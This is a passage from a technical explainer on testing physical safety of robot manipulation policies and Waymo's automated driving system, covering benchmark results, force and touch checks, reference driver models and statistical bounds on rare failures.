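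In 45 scenarios with a real arm, this system removed the right objects and retrieved the target 35 times. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google DeepMind model, succeeded 30 times, and the system from *Obstruction reasoning for robotic grasping* succeeded 28 times. The geometric measurements contributed much of the gain. In tests on synthetic images, the measurements alone identified the relations between objects better than any of the vision-language models. However, a run could count as a success even if other objects moved. The benchmark's edges also again represent which objects block the view of others.

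The confidence a robot needs before removing an object depends on what could fall, and the calculation is the same as for slowing down near a hidden pedestrian. If dropping the pan is 200 times as bad as stopping to ask someone, the robot should go ahead only when the removal is more than 99.5% likely to be safe. Tran and colleagues' confidence scores for which object to remove next differed from the actual success rate by 8 percentage points on average, and the highest scores were still too high. The scores are therefore too inaccurate to justify moving a heavy pan without other evidence.

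Other robots have no support graph and learn from experience which movements keep a stack standing. *SOMA* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that pushes a stack of two boxes. During training, it lost points when the boxes moved out of line or slipped against each other. In all four trials with the real robot, the lower box ended up less than five centimetres from its goal. But when the team shrank the boxes from 50 to 30 centimetres, the stack collapsed much more often. An engineer has to test such a policy to find the sizes and weights at which it fails.

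A robot that learns by trial and error will also drop things. In *PhysMem* (2026), a robot has to learn from failed attempts at stacking irregular stones, because the best order depends partly on friction and other properties that are hard to see. In *RecastVLA* (2026), a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model knocked down its own stack of blocks and started again. Recovering from a collapse is useful with toy blocks, but it does not prevent injury when a pan falls on someone.

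### Checks by force and touch

The robot can detect some mistakes in the graph once it touches the target. In a test lift, it raises the object a few millimetres and pauses. If the software's estimate for a box is 1 kilogram but the wrist sensor measures 1.6 kilograms, something may be resting on the box. A new image can show whether any neighbouring objects have moved.

When the target is at the bottom of a stack, the robot can instead make a short test pull to detect the load on it. With a coefficient of friction of 0.5, a 1-kilogram box starts to slide at about 4.9 newtons with no load, and at 14.7 newtons or more with another 2 kilograms on top. Smaller loads are harder to detect because they can be mistaken for higher friction. Half a kilogram on top raises the force to 7.4 newtons, but so would a coefficient of 0.75 with no load.

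Either test can miss a later collapse. After a one-centimetre pull, 19 of the cube's 20 centimetres are still under the long box and support it as well as before. The software therefore has to keep comparing forces and images with its predictions until the target is clear. It also has to react to the first few millimetres of movement, because an object that has lost its support falls 10 centimetres in 0.14 seconds, or about four frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera.

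Touch sensors in a robot's fingertips mainly protect the object in the gripper. Two fingers that each press with a force *N* can hold a weight of up to 2*μN*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction. With a coefficient of 0.4, holding 1 kilogram takes about 12 newtons per finger. The sensors in *GeoDEx* (2025) measure where an object touches each fingertip and how hard it presses. If the contact point moves across the fingertip, the object may be slipping, and the robot can grip harder or put it down. These sensors provide little information about the other objects in the pile, so the pan could fall even if the robot's grip on the baking tin were perfect.

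The rest of the arm can also hit things. *A Contact-Driven Framework for Manipulating in the Blind* (2025) uses the turning forces on the robot to detect contact anywhere along its arm, for example when it reaches past pipes under a sink to close a valve. The method detects contact reliably but locates it less accurately. Light objects may not press back hard enough to be detected. A push of 0.34 newtons, applied 15 centimetres above the shelf, tips over a 150-gram wine glass with a foot 7 centimetres across, unless the glass slides first. A detector that ignores forces below 1 newton to avoid false alarms would miss this push.

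The robot should stop if a force leaves its predicted range, a neighbouring object moves or the arm makes unexpected contact. It should usually hold still and keep its grip unchanged, because the arm may now be supporting the pile. *Hierarchical Contact-Rich Trajectory Optimization for Multi-Modal Manipulation using Tight Convex Relaxations* (2025) lets a robot change its grip only when the object would stay balanced without any force from the robot. The robot can use the same condition to decide when it is safe to let go. If the arm may be pressing on a person, holding still could keep them trapped, so the developer has to plan a way to relieve the pressure without dropping the load.

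### Hidden objects and hands within reach

Even with a correct support graph, the gripper can still hit a hidden object, such as the glass behind the cereal box. *POMDP Manipulation Planning under Object Composition Uncertainty* (2020) estimates the number of hidden objects by multiplying the hidden volume by the usual number of objects per unit of volume. If a shelf holds about 40 objects per cubic metre and the cereal box hides 10 litres, the expected number of hidden objects is 0.4. If objects are scattered at random, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.

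This estimate does not work for hands, because people put them where they want something, and a hand can arrive after the robot has checked. At 1 metre per second, a hand crosses a 20-centimetre gap in 0.2 seconds. When someone is close enough to reach in, the planner can treat the hidden space like the space behind a parked van, where a person may be out of sight, and limit the gripper's speed. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², a gripper moving at 0.25 metres per second stops within about 4 centimetres, while one moving at 1 metre per second needs 35 centimetres.

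A robot can search a hidden space by moving the clutter in front of it, but each object it moves stops supporting whatever it held up and adds a load wherever the robot puts it down. In an example from Li and colleagues, a box resting on a mug hides an envelope that also rests on the mug. The envelope enters the support graph only after the robot removes the box. When the team switched off the check after each removal, success in the kitchen scenes fell from 79 to 64%, and the total distance that other objects moved rose from 6.6 to 19.2 centimetres per scene.

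A robot can first look from another angle, using a camera on its wrist or a second one above the shelf, to see some of the hidden space without changing what supports the objects. If it still has to move something, it can put the object on a clear, level surface away from the pile, where the object can't tip a stable plate.

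## Testing robot policies in scenes they were not trained on

A robot policy is the software, such as a vision-language-action model, that chooses a robot's movements. A policy that takes a baking tin off a shelf safely in the developer's laboratory may bring down a pan in somebody's kitchen, where the shelf, the light and the objects are different. A developer can look for such failures in six steps:

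1. Choose one physical fact that the robot has to take into account, such as a pan resting on the tin.
2. Change one condition at a time, such as the layout or the camera position, and keep the rest of the scene the same.
3. Confirm that a robot can complete the task without causing harm.
4. Run closed-loop trials.
5. Label how each run failed.
6. Score harm separately from success.

Most of the tests below took place in simulation, where software can rebuild the same scene thousands of times and falling objects can't hurt anyone.

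### Choosing the physical fact

MolmoSpaces-CommonSense, which Guru and colleagues published in October 2026, has eight tasks, each built around one kind of physical knowledge. The tasks take place in 1,009 simulated indoor scenes with 413 objects, and the software also varies the positions of the camera and the robot arm. The team tested five policies that had been trained on DROID's recordings of real robot arms, but not in the simulated scenes: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and DreamZero.

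| Task | What the robot has to deal with | Set-ups | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick from clutter | Other objects surround the target | 1,000 | 18.0% |
| Pick from a pile | Other objects lie on top of the target | 1,000 | 14.0% |
| Pick from a drawer | The target is inside a closed drawer | 500 | 0% |
| Pack from clutter | All the objects must go into a box | 1,000 | 12.1% |
| Pack a pile | The same, with the objects piled up | 1,000 | 14.2% |
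| Pick by the right part | A hot pan has to be held by its handle | 500 | 26.6% |
| Stack blocks | Larger blocks must go under smaller ones | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Find the ball | One of two upturned mugs hides a ball | 1,000 | 0.3% |

No policy was best at every task. DreamZero, which predicts future images as well as movements, scored highest at picking from clutter and gripping the right part, while π0.5 was best at packing.

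### Changing one condition at a time

The first two tasks differ only in where the software puts the clutter. Placing clutter on top of the target instead of around it lowered the success rates of the three best policies by about three to four percentage points. The amount of clutter mattered more. With five or more objects close to the target, every policy succeeded less than half as often as with none. This second comparison is less well controlled, because Guru and colleagues sorted different scenes by the number of nearby objects instead of adding objects one by one to the same scene, which would have isolated the effect. TiPToP, a planner that uses a vision-language model to interpret the scene, succeeded nearly twice as often as the best policy, but clutter lowered its score too.

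In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing a single condition. They extended LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and trained policies on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. They then tested π0.5 on tasks where the arm has to move around obstacles on a table.

| Change | Success | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 2.7% |
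| Image noise | 58.0% | 3.3% |
| Robot's starting position | 60.3% | 4.7% |
| Camera viewpoint | 60.7% | 4.7% |
| Surrounding scene | 60.0% | 2.0% |
| Unfamiliar object | 56.7% | 3.3% |
| Layout of the objects | 56.3% | 6.3% |

The success rate barely changed, but collisions more than doubled when the layout changed. A developer who recorded only success would have missed this. The increase could still be due to chance, because the percentages are consistent with 300 runs per row, which would mean 19 collisions instead of 8, and one difference of that size could occur by chance among six comparisons. The training demonstrations had also varied the lighting, camera position and layout, so a policy trained without that variation might do much worse.

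How well a policy copes with a change can depend on the change's severity as well as its kind. In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) degraded the camera images in LIBERO with noise, blur, simulated weather and other effects, at several levels of severity. On one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 99.4% of runs with clean images, 97.1% at level three and 76.4% at level five. Someone who tested it only at level three would have concluded that poor images hardly affect it.

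### Confirming that the task can be done safely

A policy may fail because the task is impossible. To rule this out, Guru and colleagues ran a planner that was given the exact position of every object, and kept only the set-ups in which it succeeded, so the planner scores 100% on every task by construction. This score shows that the arm can reach the goal, but not that it can do so harmlessly, because the planner does not plan around obstacles and may knock over other objects.

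In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a stricter condition, keeping a task only if the robot had both a safe way to complete it and a more direct, unsafe way. The robot could therefore have avoided every unsafe run in their benchmark by choosing better movements.

A high rate of unsafe runs can be the fault of the task unless someone has checked that the task can be done safely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety limits to tasks that other researchers had designed. In one task, the robot moves an object from a drawer to a counter, and every successful run by every policy broke at least one limit. Either all the policies moved badly or no arm could do the task within those limits. A planner with full information about the scene could help determine which explanation is correct.

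A planner with full information is also a fairer standard of comparison than a 100% success rate. In the hardest tasks in which the arm has to avoid a human hand holding an object, Cui and colleagues found that such a planner succeeded in 87% of runs and never collided. On the same tasks, π0.5 had a success rate of 51.3% and a collision rate of 10.0%.

### Scores close to zero

A robot that always lifted one of the two mugs at random would find the ball about half the time. The best policies found it in three runs out of 1,000. They must therefore have failed to lift either mug in nearly every run, unless they preferred the empty one. They also had no memory, but the 0.3% score does not measure that weakness.

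Testing a robot's memory by which mug it lifts is useful only if the robot can lift mugs. The arm tested by Guru and colleagues scored 17.3% when it chose between two mugs at random, which implies that it lifted a mug in about 35% of runs. With a memory it scored 28.2%, so it chose the right mug about 82% of the time (28.2 ÷ 34.6), if both mugs were equally easy to lift. That figure is a much better measure of memory than either success rate, and a developer can get it directly by recording which mug the robot lifts.

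The score of 0% for picking from a drawer has the same weakness. The robot must open the drawer before it can take out the object, so a policy that can't pull the handle fails however well it models containment. In the stacking task, the robot has 40 seconds to stack as many as four blocks. A stack of four takes three placements, so a policy that got each placement right half the time would complete the stack in only one run out of eight, even if it always chose the right order.

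The pan task separates the physical fact from the skill more clearly. Success rates roughly doubled when the team counted every successful lift, not just lifts by the correct part. The policies could therefore lift the objects, but in about half of their successful lifts they gripped the wrong part. To interpret that figure, a developer would also need to know how often a random grip would land on the handle.

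### Labelling how a run failed

Guru and colleagues watched 611 videos of three policies picking objects from clutter and gave each run one of five labels. They then had vision-language models do the same, giving each model a picture with the target marked, followed by eight frames from the run. The table shows how many runs of each kind the two best models labelled correctly.

| What happened | Runs | Gemini 3.1 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 |
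|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper touched no object | 177 | 87 | 98 |
| It touched the wrong object | 157 | 126 | 104 |
| It reached the target but failed to grip it | 159 | 22 | 98 |
| It went for the target but hit clutter | 26 | 1 | 3 |
| Success | 92 | 77 | 12 |
| Total | 611 | 313 | 315 |

Both models were right about half the time but made very different mistakes. Gemini 3.1 labelled 193 runs as successes, a success rate of 32%, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 labelled only 21, a rate of 3%. The true rate was 15%. Both models also missed nearly all the collisions with clutter, which matter most for safety. Eight frames from a 20-second run are about two and a half seconds apart, and a collision can happen between them. In the simulated kitchens that Fan and colleagues studied, contact forces typically stayed above the limit for no more than a fifth of a second.

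These were models available in May 2026, and newer ones may do better, particularly if they are given more frames. Before using any model as a judge, a developer should compare its labels with human ones, separately for each type of failure. Checks based on the simulator's data are more reliable. Luo and colleagues compared their checks with human judgements of 240 videos. The checks caught 99% of the runs that people considered unsafe, and people agreed with 96% of the alarms. But these checks depend on exact positions and contact forces, which a real robot does not have.

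According to the human labels, runs in which the gripper touched the wrong object accounted for almost all of the fall in success in cluttered scenes. Guru and colleagues conclude that perception is a weak point. The label doesn't prove this, because it covers any contact with another object, including one the arm bumped into on its way to the right target. Separate labels for choosing the wrong object and for hitting it by accident would show whether to improve object recognition or movement planning.

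The three policies also tended to succeed in the same scenes. All three picked up the target in 38 of the 1,000 set-ups, when about five would be expected if their successes were independent. A second policy added as a backup may therefore fail in the same scenes as the first.

### Scoring harm separately from success

In one SafeStage task, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate, but a bottle is resting on the can. If the robot picks up the can straight away, the bottle falls, yet an ordinary success check covers only the can's final position. Luo and colleagues therefore report safe success, the share of all runs that reach the goal without triggering the hazard built into the task. After each success, they hold the arm still for five seconds to see whether anything slides or falls.

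They tested π0.5, DreamZero and two NVIDIA models, GR00T N1.7 and Cosmos3, on 97 tasks. None of the four had trained on these tasks.

| Hazard | Example | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present before the target moves | The can supports a bottle | 30.5% | 3.8% |
| Arises during the movement | An apple knocks over a stack of cans | 34.8% | 17.1% |
| Remains afterwards | An orange rolls off the plate | 35.2% | 5.6% |
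| All tasks | | 33.7% | 9.8% |

About 71% of the successful runs were unsafe. When the target supported or contained another object, nearly 90% of the successful runs were unsafe, so these policies seldom dealt with that object before moving the target.

The four safety benchmarks define an unsafe run in different ways, and only some of them use scenes that were new to the policies.

| Benchmark | What makes a run unsafe | Physical failures included | New scenes? | Main result |
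|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeStage | The robot triggers the task's hazard | Lost support, spilled contents, toppled objects, unstable placement | Yes | 33.7% success, 9.8% safe success |
| SafeVLA-Bench | A measurement passes a fixed limit | Hard contact, displaced objects, tilted or slipping loads | Mostly not | 38–56% of kitchen successes unsafe |
| LIBERO-Safety | The robot breaks a constraint, which ends the run | Collisions with obstacles, or with a hand holding an object | Hardest level only | 35–83% safe success for π0.5 at that level |
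| SafeManip | Events happen in a forbidden order | Collisions, dropped objects, spills, reaching into half-open drawers | Not in the main comparison | 29–42% of kitchen runs unsafe |

Fan and colleagues set limits that include 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement for an object the robot should leave alone, and 15 degrees of tilt for an object it is carrying. They switch off any limit the robot would have to break to complete a task, such as the tilt limit when it has to put a bottle in a wine rack. On the LIBERO benchmark, 15 policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs, yet they broke a limit in 18% to 28% of runs. In the simulated kitchens of another benchmark, RoboCasa365, the most successful policy completed the task in 81.9% of runs but did so safely in only 44.2% of runs.

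A mug that moves 6 millimetres makes a run unsafe under these rules, just as a violent impact does. Fan and colleagues therefore also score how far each measurement *x* passes its limit *L*, relative to a severe value *S*:

min(1, (*x* − *L*)/(*S* − *L*)).

For contact force, *L* is 200 newtons and *S* is 400. A force of 201 newtons scores 0.005, 300 newtons scores 0.5, and 400 newtons or more scores 1. The scale does not measure injury. The scenes contain no people, and a force of 200 newtons affects a wrist differently from a cupboard door.

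*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checks the order of events. For example, the robot must keep a stable grip on an object until releasing it, and the object must then come to rest. The paper divides violations by opportunities for them, because a robot that never picks anything up cannot drop anything. This matters for results like those from SafeStage, where GR00T had the lowest rate of hazards after the task but completed only 10.6% of its runs, so it rarely got as far as putting something down.

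By this measure, failed runs were 1.7 to 7 times as risky as successful ones, depending on the policy. In the kitchens, the risk per opportunity also rose with task length, from about 0.03 in single-step tasks to 0.075 in the longest ones. More capable policies were safer on LIBERO but not clearly safer in the kitchens.

Cui and colleagues end a run at the first violation and count it as a failure. Their success rate therefore counts only safe successes, and nobody can tell how many of the stopped runs would have reached the goal. To measure the gap between overall success and safe success, a developer would need to let simulated runs continue after a violation.

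The percentages from different benchmarks are not comparable, so a lower one is not evidence of safer robots. SafeManip's main comparison tested policies in the same kitchens that supplied their training data. Huang and colleagues also tested a version of GR00T in ten new kitchens with new objects, and it broke a rule in 71.8% of runs. This version was trained differently from the policies in the main comparison, so the new kitchens may explain only part of the difference in results.

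None of the four benchmarks has a rule about remembering an object that has gone out of sight. MolmoSpaces-CommonSense tests this but does not score harm. For a robot that works near people, a developer would have to combine the memory test with a harm score. For example, the developer could show the robot a glass, hide it behind a cereal box, and penalize the robot if its gripper knocks the glass over.

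### Warnings in the instruction

Luo and colleagues tested whether these policies, which follow written instructions, would act more safely if the instructions described the hazard. In the coffee can task, the longer instruction explained that the can was supporting the bottle and that the robot must move the bottle first. Across all tasks, such warnings lowered success from 33.7% to 22.0% and safe success from 9.8% to 5.9%. A general request to work safely made almost no difference.

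Huang and colleagues had a similar result with GR00T in the new kitchens, where a long list of safety rules reduced unsafe runs from 71.8% to 65.1%, but success fell from 43.9% to 6.9%. In the pan task, telling the policies to use the handle did not noticeably improve their grips. Adding a warning may make the instruction so unlike those in the training data that the policy stops working properly. A written warning is therefore a safeguard only if tests show that the robot acts on it.

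Further training had more effect in one small trial. Fan and colleagues collected pairs of successful runs from the same starting position, one safe and one unsafe, and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe one. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The team tested the model from new starting positions but on the same tasks, so the trial does not show whether the safer behavior carries over to an unfamiliar kitchen.

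### Tests on real robots

Fu and colleagues tested three policies on a real two-armed robot, which had to move objects, throw a small basketball, pour water and pack a doll into a box. They added noise or blur to the camera images, smeared oil on the lens or covered it with plastic. Each policy had ten attempts at each task in each condition. The table gives success rates averaged over the four tasks, and the rates for noise and blur are also averaged over three levels of severity.

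| Condition | π0.5 | StableVLA | VLA-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 83% | 60% | 58% |
| Noise | 21% | 33% | 8% |
| Blur | 57% | 47% | 23% |
| Oil on the lens | 63% | 50% | 35% |
| Plastic over the lens | 53% | 48% | 20% |

The team calls its own model, StableVLA, the most robust because its success rate fell the least when the image got worse. But π0.5 still succeeded more often in every condition except noise, because it started from a higher rate. A developer choosing between them should compare success and harm in the expected conditions rather than how far each model's success rate fell. The published scores do not record harm, such as how often the robot spilled the water.

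These trials changed only the image, so they did not test new homes, different lighting or a moved camera. LIBERO-Safety found small effects from a new viewpoint, but it used a simulator. A developer could check these effects on a real arm by repeating the same task with the camera moved a measured distance, then returning the camera to its original position and changing the lamps, then the objects, and finally the room.

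Simulation can still help to choose policies for such trials. Guru and colleagues compared their simulated results for picking from clutter with 295 runs on real arms, some in their own laboratory and others from RoboArena, a shared programme of real-robot tests. The five policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on real arms, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. The correlation between the success rates was 0.79, but with only five policies the true value could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.99. The results therefore support using simulation to rank policies more than using it to predict how often a robot will succeed in a real kitchen.

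A correct ranking of policies by success does not imply a correct ranking by harm. Fan and colleagues warn that their simulator smooths out brief, hard impacts. They also ran a small trial with a real arm, and people who watched the videos judged 4 of the 26 successful runs unsafe. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 34%.

Showing that harm is rare takes many more runs than showing that it happens. If a robot completes ten runs without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 harmless runs, and the result applies only to homes and objects like those in the test.

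## Testing driving systems on hidden hazards and in new places

Developers cannot test a car by sending children out in front of it, so they use several substitutes, each of which leaves out a different part of the real event. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo combined these substitutes before it started driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix.

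### One hidden child in five kinds of test

To test how a driving system responds when a child runs from behind a parked van into the car's path, engineers first list what can vary, such as the car's speed, the child's speed, the length of the van and the clearance beside it, and set a range for each. Ten values for each of six parameters give a million combinations, too many to run on every new version of the software. Kusano and colleagues therefore pick representative combinations and use crash records and driving data to keep the values realistic. They run few tests of conflicts that any attentive driver would avoid, or that are too sudden for anyone to avoid. But the tests cover only the variations that engineers thought to include. Varying the van's length from four to eight metres, for example, still leaves out a child who gets out of a queuing car, as the girl in Santa Monica did.

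A conventional simulator then calculates how the car and the child move and what the sensors would return. Engineers write its rules, whereas a learned simulator generates scenes from patterns in data. The test is closed-loop, so if the car brakes earlier, it reaches the child later. The engineers can make her stop halfway along the van or turn back without putting anyone at risk. The result depends on the software's delay and on how well the simulator reproduces the sensors, especially at first, when only part of her is visible. Waymo's simulator runs the car's own perception, prediction and planning software, and sets each module's processing time to the 95th percentile of its processing times on the road.

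Altered logs reduce the dependence on simulated sensors. Waymo's staff record real sensor data on a closed track as one vehicle safely passes another, and engineers then change the positions or speeds of the other road users to create a near miss. At the time of the paper, this was Waymo's most common way of making a scenario. A recording keeps the real sensor noise, but it contains only what the sensors received from where the car was. If new software slows the car or steers it away from a van blocking the view, real sensors would pick up more of the area behind the van, but the recording lacks that data. A replay may therefore understate the benefit of a careful approach unless the simulator fills in the missing data well.

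On a test track, engineers can pull a soft dummy out from behind a real van in front of a real car. For each launch, Waymo ran about 70 scenarios this way, with a specialist in the driver's seat who let the car continue even if it hit the dummy. Waymo used the results mainly to check its simulator, which had to produce at least as many collisions as the track did and, in most runs, put the car level with or ahead of its position on the track. These checks make it more likely that the simulator's errors overstate the risk of a collision. However, the track tests cover only about half a percent of the 13,000 scenarios in the full evaluation, and they involve only soft targets such as dummy pedestrians and cyclists.

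Public-road driving includes vans, children and parking habits that test designers did not anticipate. But children seldom run into the road, and when one does, the test driver usually takes over before the software responds. Waymo therefore simulates what would have happened without the takeover. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions from such takeovers in which another road user had started the conflict. Waymo's existing test scenarios did not cover 106 of them (25%), and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways the team had not anticipated. The team takes this as evidence that its scenarios already covered most conflicts. The result is also a warning about hidden hazards, because the scenarios still missed a quarter of these conflicts after Waymo had been developing the method for about six years.

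### How a reference driver model works

A collision in a test does not prove that the car drove badly, because some children appear too late for anyone to stop. Developers therefore compare the car with a reference driver model, a mathematical model of how a competent human would respond in the same situation. Waymo calls its established model NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. No human is always this attentive. For a child behind a van, the model works as follows:

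1. An analyst writes down what the driver expects, for example that nobody will enter the road, and marks the moment when the first visible evidence contradicts it.
2. The analyst marks the moment when the evidence leaves no real doubt. The time between the two is the ramp-up time.
3. A formula converts the ramp-up time into a response time.
4. The simulated driver brakes, swerves left or swerves right. Waymo tries all three and keeps the best outcome, although a human would have to choose.
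5. The simulator records whether the driver hits the child and estimates the risk of serious injury.

Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, derived a formula for the third step from recordings of American drivers:

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time,

with both times in seconds. If the child bursts into full view at once, the driver responds after 0.63 seconds. If her intention takes a second to become clear, the driver needs 1.1 seconds.

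Older models use the same response time in every situation. One well-known proposal sets this at 1.25 seconds for drivers who see brake lights ahead, twice what the formula predicts for the most sudden conflicts. *Knowing When to Move*, a 2026 review, cites research in which a model with a fixed reaction time braked later than real drivers in near misses. A car could therefore respond faster than such a model but still more slowly than an attentive human.

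The evidence for using Waymo's formula this way is thin. Engström and colleagues fitted it to 36 crashes and near-crashes in which a driver closed in on the vehicle ahead, and none involved a pedestrian. They then compared its predictions with average response times from four driving-simulator experiments, which also used braking vehicles. The formula predicted 0.94 seconds where drivers averaged 1.04, and 2.36 seconds where they averaged 3.16. When the conflict involves a pedestrian or cyclist, Waymo lowers the constant in the formula, which makes the simulated driver respond faster and the standard harder to meet.

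To pass, Waymo's software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON. This must hold for vehicles overall, for pedestrians and cyclists overall, and in each of 35 smaller groups of similar conflicts, so good results with vehicles that cut in cannot make up for poor results with pedestrians. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 1.5% for a child or 10% for an adult on foot.

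Counting collisions can still mislead developers. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new version of Waymo's software had more simulated collisions than the old one. Kusano and colleagues found that the old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo kept the new behaviour, which still met the standard. A developer who looked only at the number of collisions might have returned to the old behaviour.

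### Would an attentive driver have hit the child at 14 mph?

Waymo said its figure of 14 mph for an attentive human in the Santa Monica collision came from a "peer-reviewed model", but it did not name the model or give the calculation. NIEON is the most likely candidate because it was the company's established model at the time.

The figures used earlier for this crash allow a rough check. If the car braked at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, the girl was 5.1 metres ahead when she became visible. A driver with the same brakes who hit her at 14 mph would have started braking after about 0.5 seconds. That extra delay of about 0.3 seconds accounts for the difference between 14 mph and the car's reported 6 mph. The published formula, with its minimum of 0.63 seconds, would give a contact speed of about 16 mph. On these assumptions, Waymo compared its car with a driver who responds quickly,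 as its stricter setting for pedestrians would suggest.

The comparison's weakness is that the reference driver, NIEON, enters each conflict at the automated car's speed. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested NIEON on reconstructed crashes in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. In the version Waymo released in 2022, they explain that NIEON "inherits" everything the automated car did before the conflict, including its speed. By design, the comparison leaves out what a driver does to stay out of conflicts, which they say includes "managing occlusions". The April 2026 abstract omits the earlier sentence about inherited behaviour, so someone who read only that abstract could miss the restriction.

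If Waymo used NIEON in the usual way, it set the simulated human's speed past the queue at 17 mph to match its own car's. The table shows what happens at other speeds if the girl still appears 5.1 metres ahead.

| Approach speed | Contact speed if braking starts after 0.5 s | Contact speed if braking starts after 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 25 mph | 21 mph |
| 20 mph | 19 mph | 13 mph |
| 17 mph | 14 mph | 6 mph |
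| 15 mph | 10 mph | No contact |
| 13 mph | 4 mph | No contact |
| 12 mph | No contact | No contact |

A human driving at the 25 mph limit would have hit the girl before braking at all. One who had slowed to 12 mph because of the children and the crossing guard would have stopped in time, despite responding more slowly than the car. Waymo's figure supports the claim that its car responded faster than an attentive human would have from the same speed, but it doesn't show whether the car should have been going that fast. An investigator could examine that question by measuring how fast human drivers pass the same queue at drop-off time and running the model from each of those speeds.

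The same limitation affects any test that uses NIEON as its only standard. If a car approaches every parked van too fast, the simulated human does too. If both hit the child, the car passes because it has no more collisions than the model. A developer therefore needs a separate requirement for the approach, such as the stopping condition or a maximum contact speed.

In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD continually updates its predictions of what other road users will do and sets its own braking and steering. According to Waymo, it can also anticipate risks and avoid entering a conflict in the first place. If so, an analyst could start ReD well before the queue in Santa Monica and let it set its own speed. Waymo has released research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers could attempt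 this if they had suitable data about the scene. Their work would also provide an independent check. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), apparently the preprint of this work, had four Waymo employees among its authors, and the university received money from the company.

### Moving to another city, weather or vehicle

Waymo's cars had already driven without human drivers in the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, when the company prepared to launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Its engineers kept the test scenarios that apply in any city, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and dropped those for features the new areas lacked, such as roundabouts. They then used driving data and maps to find how the new areas differed.

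| Feature | New areas compared with Chandler |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 8 to 9 times as many |
| More than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds (San Francisco) | 50 times as likely |
| People on scooters and skateboards | 8 to 9 times as many |
| Scooter and skateboard riders within 3 m, moving faster than 5 m/s | 17 times as frequent |
| Street parking | 34% more |

The team added new scenarios for differences the old ones did not cover. In one, a person breaks away from a crowd into the car's path. In another, someone jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry. The team also parked a pickup truck near a junction to hide a scooter rider who would suddenly leave the crosswalk. Some of these riders go faster than the 4 m/s limit assumed for the hidden child in the reachable-set example.

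To test the effect of weather, Waymo repeated the entire San Francisco and Phoenix evaluation with simulated light fog. Fog mainly changes what the sensors detect and from how far away. Rain also lengthens the braking distance, so engineers have to check the sensors and also test the brakes and tyres on a wet track.

A new type of vehicle changes the sight lines and stopping distances in a test. The sensors on a lorry may be high enough to see over a parked car that would hide a child from a robotaxi, but the lorry needs more room to stop. Kusano and colleagues expect to rely more on fully simulated scenarios for heavy vehicles, because track equipment cannot reproduce every motorway speed and movement. The human standard also needs work, because its response-time formula comes from people driving passenger cars, and lorry drivers may brake and steer differently.

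Waymo published how it chose the scenarios and reported that the software met the standard for both collisions and serious-injury events. It did not publish the number of collisions in each of the 35 groups. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the software passed the hidden-pedestrian scenarios easily or by a single collision, or in how many scenarios both the car and the simulated human hit a child.

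Developers preparing for a new kind of road can also miss something basic about it, as Waymo's recalls over closed freeway lanes showed. A new road type needs its own list of physical hazards, even if the software has already driven millions of miles on city streets.

### What a series of clean tests can establish

Suppose the car avoids the dummy in every one of *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean series is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

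(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This gives the 1% bound for 300 harmless robot runs. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 harmless runs. One failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and represent the conditions of use. Running the same simulated scene 300 times mostly repeats one trial. Kusano and colleagues ran their whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, and the collision score usually changed by no more than 1.5%. This is good evidence that the simulator gives consistent results, but the repeated runs don't test the software on any new scenes.

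Unrepresentative trials can cause a larger error. Suppose all 300 runs use a parked van, but one in ten children on real streets comes out from a queue of cars, and the software fails in half of those cases. The overall failure rate is then at least 5%, five times the calculated bound. Adding more runs with vans of different colours will not reveal these failures.

Public datasets of hidden road users have a similar difficulty. If the 600 samples that BeyondSight selected were independent, we could be 95% confident that a system with no collisions on them had a failure rate below 0.5%. But they came from only about 150 recordings, and samples half a second apart show nearly the same scene. If each recording counts as one trial, the bound is 2% at best.

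Reconstructed crashes allow closed-loop tests of rare events, but few are suitable. Scanlon and colleagues started with ten years of fatal crashes around Chandler and found 16 conflicts in which Waymo's simulated car had to react urgently to someone else's mistake. The car prevented 12 of the collisions and reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. The difference of two collisions could easily be chance, and the comparison again starts both drivers at the speed chosen by Waymo's software.

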